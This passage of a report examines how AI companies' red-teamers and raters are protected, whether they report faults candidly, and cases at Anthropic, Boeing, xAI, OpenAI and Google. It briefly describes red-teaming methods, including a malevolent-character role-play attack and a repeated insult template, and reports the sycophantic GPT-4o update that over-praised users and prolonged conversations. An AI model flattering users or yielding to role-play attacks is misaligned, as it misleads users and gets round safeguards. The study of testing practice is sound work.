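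The attackers also selected themselves, because they worked in batches of five conversations and could stop after any batch. About 50 people made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, or more than 600 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. The finding that red-teamers enjoyed the task may therefore largely mean that those who enjoyed it carried on. Employees who are told to attend a session are not self-selected in this way.

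The questions also differed. Anthropic asked reviewers how a task had just made them feel, whereas *AURA* asked about sleep, nightmares and the effects of a job that many had held for years. A tester could enjoy outwitting a chatbot and still feel uneasy about it that night. Anthropic was also paying for the work and would decide whether to offer the reviewers more. Their responses did not include names, which would have reassured some of them.

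The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both found low average levels of distress, though a minority in *AURA* described more severe distress. Because one survey covered only nine red-teamers and the other 15 transcript reviewers, they can't establish how large that minority is among professional red-teamers.

The protections also affected the data. Because workers picked their own subjects, most attacks concerned discrimination, hate speech and violence, and relatively few concerned child abuse, self-harm or human trafficking. Reluctance may not be the only reason, but a company that lets testers avoid the worst subjects has to find willing people to cover them. Pay affected the data too, because Anthropic paid most attackers by the batch. Some earned money quickly by reusing one template, which asked for an insulting word, beginning with a given letter, for some group. The company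 learned little from these repeated attacks.

Anthropic's own staff also attacked the models informally and found a method the crowdworkers had missed, asking the model to play a malevolent character. The published mood scores do not cover these staff, and even the company's most open account of its testers' wellbeing mentions them only as a source of better attacks.

### What workers hear beforehand

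Clear warnings like Anthropic's are not universal. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 people who design sensitive tasks for crowdworkers, 16 of them in industry and seven at universities. Nine had set tasks that involved attacking a model. (Alice Qian also led *AURA*, under the name Alice Qian Zhang.)

The designers disagreed about what counts as a warning. Some thought an honest description of the task was enough. One listed only keywords such as "toxicity". Others added a general notice that "there might be sensitive or controversial material", and a few described the content or its possible effects, including "fear and depression". Most worked out their approach alone or copied a colleague's template.

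Among those who held back, a common reason was that a warning might change the answers, since people told that a job advertisement may be biased will look for bias. Some feared that warnings and screening would shrink the pool of workers and delay the project. One assumed that people who spend all day online have already seen such material. Another wanted to wait until a worker's second or third task to raise the subject, to avoid putting anyone off at the start.

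There is little reason to worry that a content warning will change red-teamers' answers, because someone whose job is to make a model produce racist abuse already knows what to look for. The worry is more reasonable for rating, where a company may want a spontaneous reaction, but a designer can usually name the subject without hinting at the right answer. For example, "You will read messages about suicide" does not reveal which messages are dangerous.

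Other designers thought that failing to warn workers damaged the data. One noticed more short, vague answers when warnings were inadequate, and guessed that people were trying not to dwell on painful memories. Suppose 100 people sign up to label messages, and 20 of them would find the content unbearable. After a clear warning, those 20 decline, and the designer gets careful labels from the other 80, who are somewhat less sensitive as a group. After a vague warning, all 100 begin, but many of the 20 rush or leave. The designer loses much of the 20 people's judgement either way, but the vague warning also distresses them. A vague warning does add useful labels when a sensitive person perseveres and answers well. One designer wanted such people, and so did not use the platform's option to recruit only workers who had agreed to see sensitive material.

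Designers often learned of harm late, if at all. One was shocked when a worker said that a task had given him PTSD. Another had stopped asking for comments, believing that workers exaggerate when given a chance to complain. On one platform, people who left a task early never saw the feedback form, so those with the most feedback had no way to give it. A designer at another company avoided this by showing a form whenever someone tried to quit.

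These are the designers' own accounts, and Qian and colleagues did not test whether warnings improve or distort the answers. They also studied crowdworkers, who can leave more easily than staff by closing the browser. Leaving may cost them money, since one designer told workers that quitting early would not count against them but paid only those who finished. A salaried engineer who walks out of a session keeps the day's pay, but colleagues will see it happen. A vague invitation is therefore arguably worse for the engineer, who may not learn what the session involves until it is awkward to leave.

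### What companies put in writing

Anthropic's 2022 paper is unusually specific about its safeguards for crowdworkers and freelancers. Besides the warnings, free choice of subject and previews, it recommended breaks and switching to less harmful tasks, a mild form of rotation that workers were left to arrange themselves. *When Testing AI Tests Us* reports that OpenAI stresses "mental health resources, fair compensation, and informed consent" in its account of external red-teaming, which also concerns people from outside the company.

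Microsoft's public guidance on red-teaming language models calls the work "mentally taxing". Gillespie and colleagues draw on this guidance and on documents from OpenAI and Anthropic to list possible safeguards: warnings, opt-outs, breaks, mood checks and a choice of subject. They point out that volunteers and crowdworkers get only the safeguards that organisers are willing to provide.

Other public material about red teams is closer to publicity or a plea for kindness, and neither of the following examples says what a tester may refuse. Google made a short film about its red-teamers that has had more than a million views. At the DEF CON hacker convention in 2024, four red-teamers from Meta urged the audience to "be kind to your red teams!" because they deal with some of humanity's worst subjects.

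An engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI could not rely on either company's statement about outside testers. Staff may well be better protected in practice, through health insurance, counselling schemes and unpublished internal rules. But those rules are much harder for an outsider to check than a published promise, which can be compared with what testers say happened.

A written rule alone doesn't guarantee much. One of Qian's interviewees said their company's guidelines told designers to inform workers about risks, but that "there would be no consequences" for ignoring them. At another company, a quality assurance department reviewed every task before it went out. This review seems much more likely to protect a tester, because it doesn't rely on designers with deadlines to follow the rules voluntarily.

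Employers also have reasons not to monitor testers' wellbeing closely. Gillespie and colleagues observe that monitoring can turn into surveillance, and that severe findings increase an employer's legal risk. They also criticise organisers who call a red-teaming event safe because nobody used the therapists on call. People may stay away because they feel fine, but also because they fear for their jobs, are ashamed to ask or have no time to spare because of their targets. A company that counts only visits to its counsellor cannot tell whether the testers who stay away are well.

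## Studies of candor and its effect on ratings

A tester who agreed freely and feels well may still decide not to mention a fault. Most of the evidence on this comes from other workplaces, where researchers have asked employees what they hide from their bosses and why.

### Why employees keep bad news to themselves

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that powerful forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about problems. Their paper is theoretical and presents no new data. They described this silence as collective, because colleagues swap stories, watch what happens to people who complain, and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

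Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals, all of them part-time business students. Of these, 34 (85 per cent) recalled feeling unable to raise an issue with a boss even though they thought it important. A single occasion was enough to count, and most people who have held a job for four years, the average here, have probably kept quiet at least once. A more worrying finding is that only about half generally felt comfortable raising concerns. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a larger survey, of 845 line managers, in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

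The interviewees feared five results of speaking up, and many named more than one. The last column is an inference from these fears, which the interviewers did not test:

| Feared result | Share of the 40 | Would hiding the speaker's name help? |
|---|---|---|
| Others see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% | Yes |
| A working relationship suffers | 27.5% | Yes |
| Nothing changes | 25% | No |
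| They lose a job or promotion | 22.5% | Yes |
| Someone else gets hurt or embarrassed | 20% | No |

Fewer than a quarter mentioned punishment, so a company's promise not to retaliate leaves most of these fears in place. A red-teamer may trust that promise and still not want to be the person who always delays the launch. About a third also said they stayed silent because they were too new or too junior.

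Process problems were among the subjects people most often avoided. An employee of a non-profit organisation said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything". Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 thought colleagues knew about the same issue and were keeping quiet too. An AI company should therefore be careful about treating agreement among its testers as confirmation, because if ten people share a reason for not mentioning a fault, their silence is hardly better evidence than one person's.

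Some people stay silent without feeling afraid. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used interviews at a large corporation, then surveys, in four studies of what employees take for granted about speaking up. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes them as saying that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". They developed measures for five unspoken beliefs, which the blog post *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists: the boss will take criticism of a project personally, employees need solid data or a solution before they speak, they must not go over the boss's head, they must not embarrass the boss, and speaking up will hurt their careers. These beliefs helped predict who stayed silent even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for other known influences.

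The rule about having solid data before speaking up matters most for AI testing, because a tester's early unease is often only a feeling. The OpenAI staff who thought the GPT-4o update seemed slightly off had no measurement to support them, but some said so anyway. A tester who followed this rule would have waited for better evidence, and the update might have launched before they spoke up.

### Why a good team may report more faults

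Amy Edmondson, a management scholar at Harvard, studied medication errors in eight hospital units in the 1990s. She expected better-run teams to make fewer errors, but they had higher recorded error rates. The recorded rates differed about tenfold between units. A second researcher, who did not know the rates, visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded error rate. Edmondson concluded that the open units were probably reporting more of their errors rather than making more. Eight units are too few to settle the matter, but when a red team reports very few problems, that could also reflect underreporting.

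Edmondson later studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She said the open teams had psychological safety, a shared belief that members can take interpersonal risks such as admitting an error or asking for help. Teams with more of it discussed mistakes and sought feedback more often, and teams that did so tended to perform better. The study was correlational, so good performance may also have made people feel safe.

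Employees who care about their organisation's purpose have a reason to speak up even when it is uncomfortable. Tangirala and Ramanujam (2008), in *Employee Silence on Critical Work Issues*, surveyed 606 nurses in 30 work groups. Nurses who identified with their group or felt committed to their profession withheld concerns less often, especially where the group as a whole thought managers made decisions fairly. The psychologist Dominic Packer has argued that a group's most loyal members will dissent when they believe it is harming itself, while less attached members keep quiet or leave. Many people join AI companies because they worry about AI's dangers, and they may be unusually willing to report a fault.

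But loyalty can also encourage concealment. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, found that employees who identified strongly with their employer and believed in returning favours were more willing to do things like hide a product's defects from customers. What people identify with probably matters. A tester who finds a dangerous answer the night before a launch has a reason to report it if they are devoted to making AI safe, but a reason to wait if they are devoted to beating a rival company. Many employees will feel both kinds of loyalty, so their employer should not rely on its mission to keep them candid.

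### Named, confidential and anonymous answers

A 1994 experiment by David Antonioni studied a situation similar to that of an employee who must judge a manager's product. At an insurance company, 183 employees rated 38 managers. Some knew that the manager would see their names, and the others answered anonymously. The named employees gave higher ratings. The experiment did not show which ratings were more accurate, but signing the form could not have changed how good the managers were.

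Confidentiality seems to reassure people less than anonymity does. Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The Impact of Anonymity on Responses to Sensitive Questions*, asked students who had cheated on a task whether they had cheated. Under anonymity 74 per cent admitted it, compared with 25 per cent of those promised only confidentiality. Admitting to cheating is more shameful than reporting a fault in a chatbot, so the gap among testers is probably smaller. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson found that even under "anonymous and very private conditions", people substantially under-reported both being gay and disliking gay people.

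Anonymous answers can also be careless. *Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments with college students. Students who answered anonymously could not be held to account for sloppy answers. They sometimes admitted to more unflattering things, but their reports were consistently less accurate and they put less thought into the questions. The experiments suggest that some of the extra admissions, which earlier researchers had often treated as proof of honesty, may have been mistakes.

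An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect a launch. Suppose a company gives a new model 1,000 tests and will release it only if it fails no more than 15 per cent. The model fails 200, or 20 per cent. If staff answer anonymously, they report 95 per cent of the failures they see, or 190, so the measured failure rate is 19 per cent. If they sign their names, they report 70 per cent, or 140, and the measured rate is 14 per cent. The company would therefore release the model if staff signed their reports, but not if they answered anonymously. It would release this model at any reporting rate of 75 per cent or lower.

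Carelessness, by contrast, can raise the measured failure rate. If the anonymous staff also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the 800 good answers, they add 40 false alarms, and the measured rate rises to 23 per cent. The company still makes the right decision here, but it might not with a better model. If a model actually failed 12 per cent of the tests, staff would report 114 real failures and 44 false alarms, giving a measured rate of 15.8 per cent, just over the limit.

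A company can estimate both errors by mixing in answers that outside experts have already judged. If named staff report only 35 of 50 planted failures, they are probably missing about 30 per cent of the real ones too, and dividing the reported failure rate of 14 per cent by 0.7 gives the true rate of 20 per cent. The correction works only if staff cannot recognise the planted answers and are equally reluctant to report real and planted failures. They may be more reluctant to report real ones, which can be someone's fault and may delay a friend's project.

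The effect of signing a report depends on who will read it. In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, Lerner and Tetlock found that people who must justify themselves to an audience tend to shift towards its views if they know them, and tend to think more carefully if they don't. This suggests that companies might avoid both careless anonymous reports and timid signed ones by having testers send signed reports to a reviewer who has no stake in the launch and has not said what result to expect. Signatures also let the reviewer ask testers what they meant. If Anthropic's staff survey had been truly anonymous, the company could not have followed up on the five higher-risk answers, and any misunderstandings would have gone uncorrected.

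### Boeing employees who approve Boeing's aircraft

The closest parallel to AI companies' self-testing is in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few staff to review every part of a new Boeing aircraft, so it authorises some Boeing employees to approve designs and witness tests on its behalf. In that role they are supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing pays and promotes them.

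In November 2016 Boeing asked these employees about undue pressure, and 523 had replied by the end of the month. The House Transportation Committee (2020) later published the company's slides about the results in a hearing record:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I understand the process for reporting undue pressure | 97% |
| I encounter situations where I perceive potential undue pressure | 39% |
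| I have experienced undue pressure from beyond my direct reporting structure | 24% |
| I am comfortable raising potential undue pressure with my management | 90% |
| I am confident the process will effectively address the issue | 82% |
| I am concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure | 29% |

The 39 per cent became the best-known figure. The House Transportation Committee wrote in its final report that this share "believed they had experienced undue pressure", but the statement they had agreed with was about *potential* pressure. If all 523 answered it, about 204 people perceived such situations, about 163 of them more than once. The 24 per cent is better evidence of actual pressure, but it leaves out any pressure from people's own line managers. Some respondents complained that they could not give a neutral answer, so a few who were unsure may have had to agree or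 disagree.

Nine in ten employees were comfortable raising pressure with their managers, yet almost three in ten feared the consequences of reporting it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 per cent must have given both answers. Perhaps these employees trusted their own manager but not more senior ones, as the written comments suggest. The slides summarise a common theme as "Direct management tends to understand undue pressure" and trace many concerns to people higher up.

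When the committee questioned him in 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, stressed that 97 per cent of respondents understood how to report pressure. The committee objected that he had ignored the 39 per cent. Employees who know how to report pressure may still be afraid to do so. The FAA had also interviewed about 50 of the employees around the time of the survey, and according to Boeing's slides it found no case of undue pressure that the company had failed to address. This is compatible with the survey, because Boeing may have dealt with the cases people mentioned. People may also have been less open in an interview than in the survey.

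Boeing's definition of undue pressure is broader than coercion, and an AI company could borrow much of it. Besides threats and using pay to bully employees, it covers giving them too little time for the job or conflicting duties, and "shopping" for an employee who will reach the result that management wants. A manager who gets an unwelcome safety rating and quietly asks a second rater for another would be shopping in this sense, but asking a second rater about every output would be ordinary quality control.

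The survey does not show that pressure caused the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Bloomberg reported that it covered employees working on a range of airliners, and its comments singled out the 787, not the MAX. In the committee's other evidence on the MAX, some staff were candid with colleagues, but the regulator did not learn what they knew. One of the authorised employees asked whether repeated activation of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down, would be a problem. Boeing's engineers and test pilots decided that it would be no worse than a single activation. In both crashes the software activated repeatedly. Boeing documents also recorded that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to react could lose the aircraft, but the company could find no record of having shared them with the FAA.

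### What changed after the law did

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act made it illegal for supervisors at companies that build airliners to interfere with employees who do certification work for the FAA, for instance by harassing, berating or threatening them, and it allowed civil penalties. It also counts assigning these employees other duties that conflict with their certification work as interference. This protection is unusually broad because an employee can have conflicting duties without anyone meaning harm.

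In August 2021, the FAA raised new concerns about whether Boeing let these employees act independently, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that the company also agreed that year to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure at its South Carolina factory. Those allegations went back several years, so they are weak evidence of whether the new law worked.

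The best evidence on that comes from an expert panel that the Act set up. It held more than 250 interviews and published its findings in 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. Boeing had moved the certifying employees into a separate reporting line, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some employees said that after they raised concerns, their bosses' behaviour changed or they were given new assignments they hadn't asked for. Some still reported in practice to their old supervisors.

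Boeing also had an anonymous reporting system called Speak Up. Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not confirm that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically, and the manager who investigated a report might be in the same chain of command as the person who made it. People who submitted reports did not always learn the outcome. A Boeing manager admitted to Aviation Week that the company had not done enough to tell its certifying staff what happened after someone raised a concern. Failing to report back can easily discourage people from speaking up, given that a quarter of Milliken's interviewees had kept quiet because they expected nothing to change.

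In April 2024 the engineers' union, SPEEA (2024), said that two certifying engineers had received damaging performance reviews after they "stuck to their guns" under heavy pressure from Boeing. The union filed a complaint with the labour regulator because Boeing would not release a report it wanted for one engineer's appeal. This is the union's account of the dispute, but it illustrates that performance reviews are hard to police because a manager can nearly always find another reason for a low mark.

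Other evidence is more hopeful, though it comes from the company itself. Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reported that staff answered every repeated question more positively in a November 2025 survey than they had nine months earlier. The survey covered the whole workforce, so the certifying employees' answers could have followed a different trend.

AI testers usually have fewer protections than Boeing's certifying staff had even before 2020. No regulator has authorised them to act on its behalf or interviews them about pressure, and few have a formal definition of pressure to cite. An AI company that asked its testers Boeing's survey questions might get better or worse results than Boeing did, but the aviation figures are no reason to assume that testers who don't complain are free of pressure.

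### Asking about pressure with a coin

If 29 per cent of staff fear the consequences of reporting pressure, some may also be afraid to report it in a survey. A statistical method called randomised response addresses this by making it impossible to tell what any one answer means.

In another invented example, a company asks 100 testers, "Have you felt pressed to soften a rating?" Each tester first tosses a coin privately. Those who get heads answer "yes" regardless, and those who get tails answer truthfully. If 62 testers say "yes", about 50 of them did so because of the coin, which leaves about 12 who said it because it was true. Those 12 come from the roughly 50 testers who got tails, so an estimated 24 per cent of testers felt pressed.

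A manager who sees a "yes" cannot know whether the tester felt pressed or got heads. With these numbers, only about 39 per cent of those who answer "yes" felt pressed (24 divided by 62). A nervous tester might still say "no" whatever the coin shows, because a "no" removes the suspicion that they felt pressed.

The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 100 testers, the margin of error around the 24 per cent is about 19 percentage points either way, compared with about 8 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. To match that precision, the company would need roughly five times as many testers. In a group of 16, the size of Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, the margin would be nearly 50 points, which would make the result useless.

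Randomised response also depends on people answering as the coin tells them to. If five of the 50 who get heads refuse to say "yes" because it isn't true, the share of "yes" answers falls to 57 per cent, and the estimate drops from 24 to 14 per cent. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) tried the method in nine national surveys of American adults, one by telephone and eight online, and found that respondents were unable or unwilling to carry it out properly. AI staff are probably better than most people at following a statistical procedure, but they may be quicker to see that "no" is the safest answer. For most companies, a survey run by a trusted outsider seems more practical than randomised response.

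### How raters' judgement drifts

Even candid raters make mistakes that follow patterns, and one cause is fatigue. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of the hand, a task modelled on watching radar screens. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Rating chatbot answers is more varied work, but many safety tests also consist of long runs of harmless material with an occasional dangerous item.

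Rare targets are even harder to spot. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. If raters of text behave in the same way, they will miss a larger share of a safer model's failures because those failures are rarer. For example, if 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful and raters miss 30 of them, they would report a failure rate of 0.7 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

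*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found almost the reverse. Volunteers judged whether faces looked threatening, and as the researchers made threatening faces rarer, the volunteers began to call neutral faces threatening. The same thing happened when volunteers judged whether research proposals were unethical. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Wolfe's volunteers gave up too soon when looking for something that was either there or not, while Levari's had to decide where a vague category ended and moved the boundary. For a rater, checking for a leaked password is something like the first task, and judging whether an answer is insulting is something like the second.

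Exposure to abuse can also make people less sensitive to it. In Poland, Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) had some volunteers read many hateful comments, and these volunteers then rated hate speech as less offensive than a comparison group did. The experiment had only 76 participants, but the same paper's two national surveys showed a similar pattern among people who often came across such comments. If full-time raters become hardened in this way, they will rate the model's insults as less offensive over the months even if the insults stay just as bad, and the company may mistake this for progress.

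A company could detect drift by having raters score the same 50 answers every month, mixed in with new ones. Since those answers stay the same, a fall in their scores would mean that the raters had changed. Repeating a few items at the beginning and end of a shift would also reveal fatigue. These results would give the company its own reason to let raters take breaks without having to explain why.

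### Who does the rating

People with different backgrounds and beliefs judge different things to be harmful. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed 252 people's ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. Judgements of what was unsafe varied with race, gender and age, and often with a combination of them, so comparing all men with all women would have hidden some of the differences. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found that raters who held more racist beliefs were less likely to see anti-Black language as toxic.

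Background is nevertheless a poor guide to any one person's ratings. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, found that adding raters' age, gender, education or sexuality did not significantly improve predictions of how each rater would judge toxic comments. Groups can differ on average while the people within each group differ far more. A company therefore can't rely on one Muslim engineer to judge what Muslims will find offensive. It needs several raters from each group it cares about, which is difficult if those raters are also the ones who most want to avoid the material.

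Suppose a company has 100 raters, 30 of whom belong to a group that the content insults. Those 30 call 40 per cent of the outputs harmful and the other 70 call 20 per cent harmful, so the average is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 20, or 26 per cent. If 20 of the 30 opt out, as they should be free to do, only ten of the remaining 80 raters belong to the targeted group, and the average falls to (10 × 40 + 70 × 20) ÷ 80, or 22.5 per cent.

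The company can correct this by reweighting, which means counting each of the ten remaining raters three times so that they represent the original 30. The figure is then (10 × 3 × 40 + 70 × 20) ÷ 100, which is 26 per cent again.

Reweighting works only if the ten who stayed judge the outputs as the 20 who left would have, and they might not, because people who find the insults most harmful have the most reason to leave. Suppose the 20 who left would have called 46 per cent of the outputs harmful, while the ten who stayed call 28 per cent harmful. The average for all 30 is still 40 per cent, so the true overall figure is still 26 per cent. But reweighting now gives 0.3 × 28 + 0.7 × 20, or 22.4 per cent, and most of the error remains. The company could not detect this from the remaining ratings. It could get some idea by asking everyone to rate a few mild examples before they decide whether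 to continue, then checking whether the people who left had been stricter.

Reweighting also magnifies the effect of one rater's quirks. If one of the ten calls everything harmful, the overall figure rises by 1.8 points, compared with 0.6 points for one person in the full group of 30. And the company has to record who belongs to the targeted group, which staff may not want their employer to know.

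The company must also decide whose opinion the figure should represent. The 26 per cent reflects a workforce in which 30 per cent belong to the targeted group. If only 10 per cent of users do, the figure for users would be 22 per cent, assuming that they judge as the raters do. But a single average would hide the serious problem that the model insults that tenth of its users in 40 per cent of these outputs. Reporting the two groups' figures separately avoids the choice.

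### Whether staff judge as users do

AI companies have occasionally compared their own researchers' judgements with those of the people they pay to rate answers. When OpenAI trained a model to summarise text, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) reported that contractors picked the same summary as the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported lower agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers on the company's early chatbot, at about 63 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected if both chose at random between two answers.

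OpenAI trained its contractors and gave them regular feedback so that they would judge summaries as its researchers did, while Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers follow their own intuitions. The difference in agreement may therefore partly reflect training, though judging a chatbot's answers is also a broader task than judging summaries. Users get no such training, so Anthropic's lower figure is probably the better guide to how far staff and the public agree, but it is still indirect because crowdworkers are not a typical sample of users.

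Staff can be right when they disagree with users. The OpenAI testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update were better judges of it than the users in the trial. Someone who asks a chatbot for help making a weapon will also be pleased with an answer that any safety rater should fail. Staff are well placed to judge whether an answer breaks the company's rules or reveals something dangerous, but less well placed to judge whether it would humiliate a teenager or mislead someone with little education. A company would do better to ask people who resemble the users at risk about those harms.

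## Reported cases inside AI companies

Most research on candor comes from hospitals, insurers and aircraft factories. Evidence about how AI companies treat their staff comes largely from reporters, who rely on leaked documents and employees who often ask not to be named. Some stories cover whether staff could refuse an unpleasant task, and others cover what a company did when its testers found a fault.

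### xAI asks staff for their faces

In July 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had asked more than 200 employees to film their faces while they talked. The recordings were for an internal project called Skippy, which was under way that April. Most of the employees were AI tutors, who rate and label material for training xAI's chatbot, Grok. The tutors were giving data about themselves rather than testing a model, but the case is relevant because the request came from the employer that assigns their rating work.

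The Wall Street Journal later quoted from a transcript of a staff meeting about the project. According to MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*, which summarises the Journal's story, a company lawyer said xAI needed the data to teach avatars to look and act like people. The release form gave xAI a perpetual, royalty-free licence to recreate and distribute employees' likenesses. Several people asked whether they could change their minds later. The project leader replied that anyone with concerns could contact the people listed on a slide.

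Business Insider reported that some staff refused to take part. A week after the meeting, xAI told its tutors that it expected them to "actively participate in gathering or providing data". Tutors who signed before this notice may have felt free to refuse, but those who signed afterwards had reason to think refusing meant failing at the job. This looks more like undue influence than coercion, because an expectation is not an open threat.

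The perpetual licence also prevented tutors from withdrawing permission to use their faces, even if they disliked the result. In July xAI released Ani, a flirtatious female companion that undresses for users. The Express Tribune's *xAI reportedly collected employee biometric data to develop Ani Grok chatbot* (2025) adds that some tutors had worried about deepfakes and asked why the job required personal data at all.

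The evidence about xAI's request is fairly strong because it includes documents and a transcript, but the evidence about what happened to those who refused is weak. Neither MediaPost nor The Express Tribune describes xAI punishing anyone, and neither includes a response from the company.

### Forms that warn of disturbing material

The tutors' ordinary work could be worse than Skippy. In September 2025, Business Insider (2025) interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers, and 12 had come across sexually explicit material, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. One person had quit because there was so much of it. Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* quotes another former worker as saying, "It actually made me sick." Some felt they were eavesdropping, because users did not seem to realise that people would listen to their conversations.

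Tutors had signed forms acknowledging that they might encounter such content. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI had sent its data staff a waiver of this kind in the spring of 2025, warning that the material could be traumatising. Many already had the job, so refusing the material could have put their income at risk. The signatures show that tutors received the warning, but judging whether they could refuse would require knowing what xAI did with people who didn't sign.

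It is also unclear what xAI did with the tutors' discoveries. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of such images from American companies, told Business Insider that xAI had filed none for 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have filed reports. But xAI launched most of Grok's sexual features in 2025, so the lack of reports for 2024 does not show that managers ignored what tutors told them later.

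The workers had different reasons for talking. xAI laid off about 500 people in the same month, many of them from the team that labels data. People who have just lost a job can speak more freely than current employees, but they may also be angrier. With twelve separate accounts, it is hard to doubt that tutors encountered this material, but the accounts don't show how common it was, because people who had seen something shocking had more reason to talk to a reporter.

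### The people who read ChatGPT's darkest conversations

OpenAI also has staff who read disturbing material, though they review users' conversations instead of provoking a model. When its software detects a user planning to hurt someone else, the company sends the conversation to "a small team" that can ban the account, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. It opens with a woman called Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. (Other people read ordinary chats to help improve the models, as Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*.)

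OpenAI and the Pulitzer Center agree that the team is small, so each member is exposed to more cases. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If software passed on one in every thousand of those cases, each member of a team of ten would get 56 a week from that category alone. A reader who takes a break leaves more for colleagues and perhaps leaves somebody in danger for longer, which is a strong reason to keep reading even when the manager is kind and the rules allow breaks.

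Reading is a large part of this job, so the readers presumably expected some of the material. A better test of their freedom would be whether they can move to other work at OpenAI without losing pay or rank. OpenAI's description covers the team's policy training and power to ban accounts, but not the terms on which members can leave the team.

Testing can also affect people in ways that a trauma questionnaire would miss. In 2024 OpenAI gave outside red-teamers early access to a new voice for ChatGPT. Some of them told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when testing ended, according to the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Nothing suggests that this harmed them, but testers who grow fond of a model may judge it less critically.

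### Google's staff and Bard

Employees who tested Google's chatbot Bard were outspoken about it, and the company launched it anyway. In February 2023, as Google hurried to answer ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked employees across the company to spend two to four hours testing Bard, CNBC reported. Participants would earn a badge on their internal profiles. The badge is too small a reward to count as undue influence, though it also lets colleagues see who has not helped.

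Many of the testers criticized Bard harshly. Bloomberg reported their comments that April, based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar", and others said its advice on landing a plane or scuba diving could get someone killed. One employee called Bard worse than useless and asked Google not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

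Members of Google's responsible-AI group submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led the group, overruled them. Gennai disputed this, saying she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who chose a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21.

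Documents, many interviews and a named executive's answer make this one of the better-supported cases. Thousands of colleagues read the testers' criticism. The case shows that a company can collect frank reports from its staff, weigh them against a rival's head start and still release the product. Whether Google was wrong to release it depends partly on how well the "experimental" warnings protected users, and the testers' comments cannot establish that.

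### The testers who disliked GPT-4o

The launch of the sycophantic GPT-4o update two years later followed a similar course. According to OpenAI, some testers felt the model was "slightly off". Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and found that the testers' objections were more precise.

Engineers had built many versions of the update. The company narrowed them down by their scores for intelligence and safety, then tested a handful on some users. Users preferred the answers from one version, HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tested HH. A member said the team found that HH did too much to prolong conversations and gave too much praise. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, so at least some testers had identified the problem before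 the launch.

OpenAI released HH on Friday, April 25, and decided by Sunday to withdraw it. It went back to a March version called GG, which also had problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

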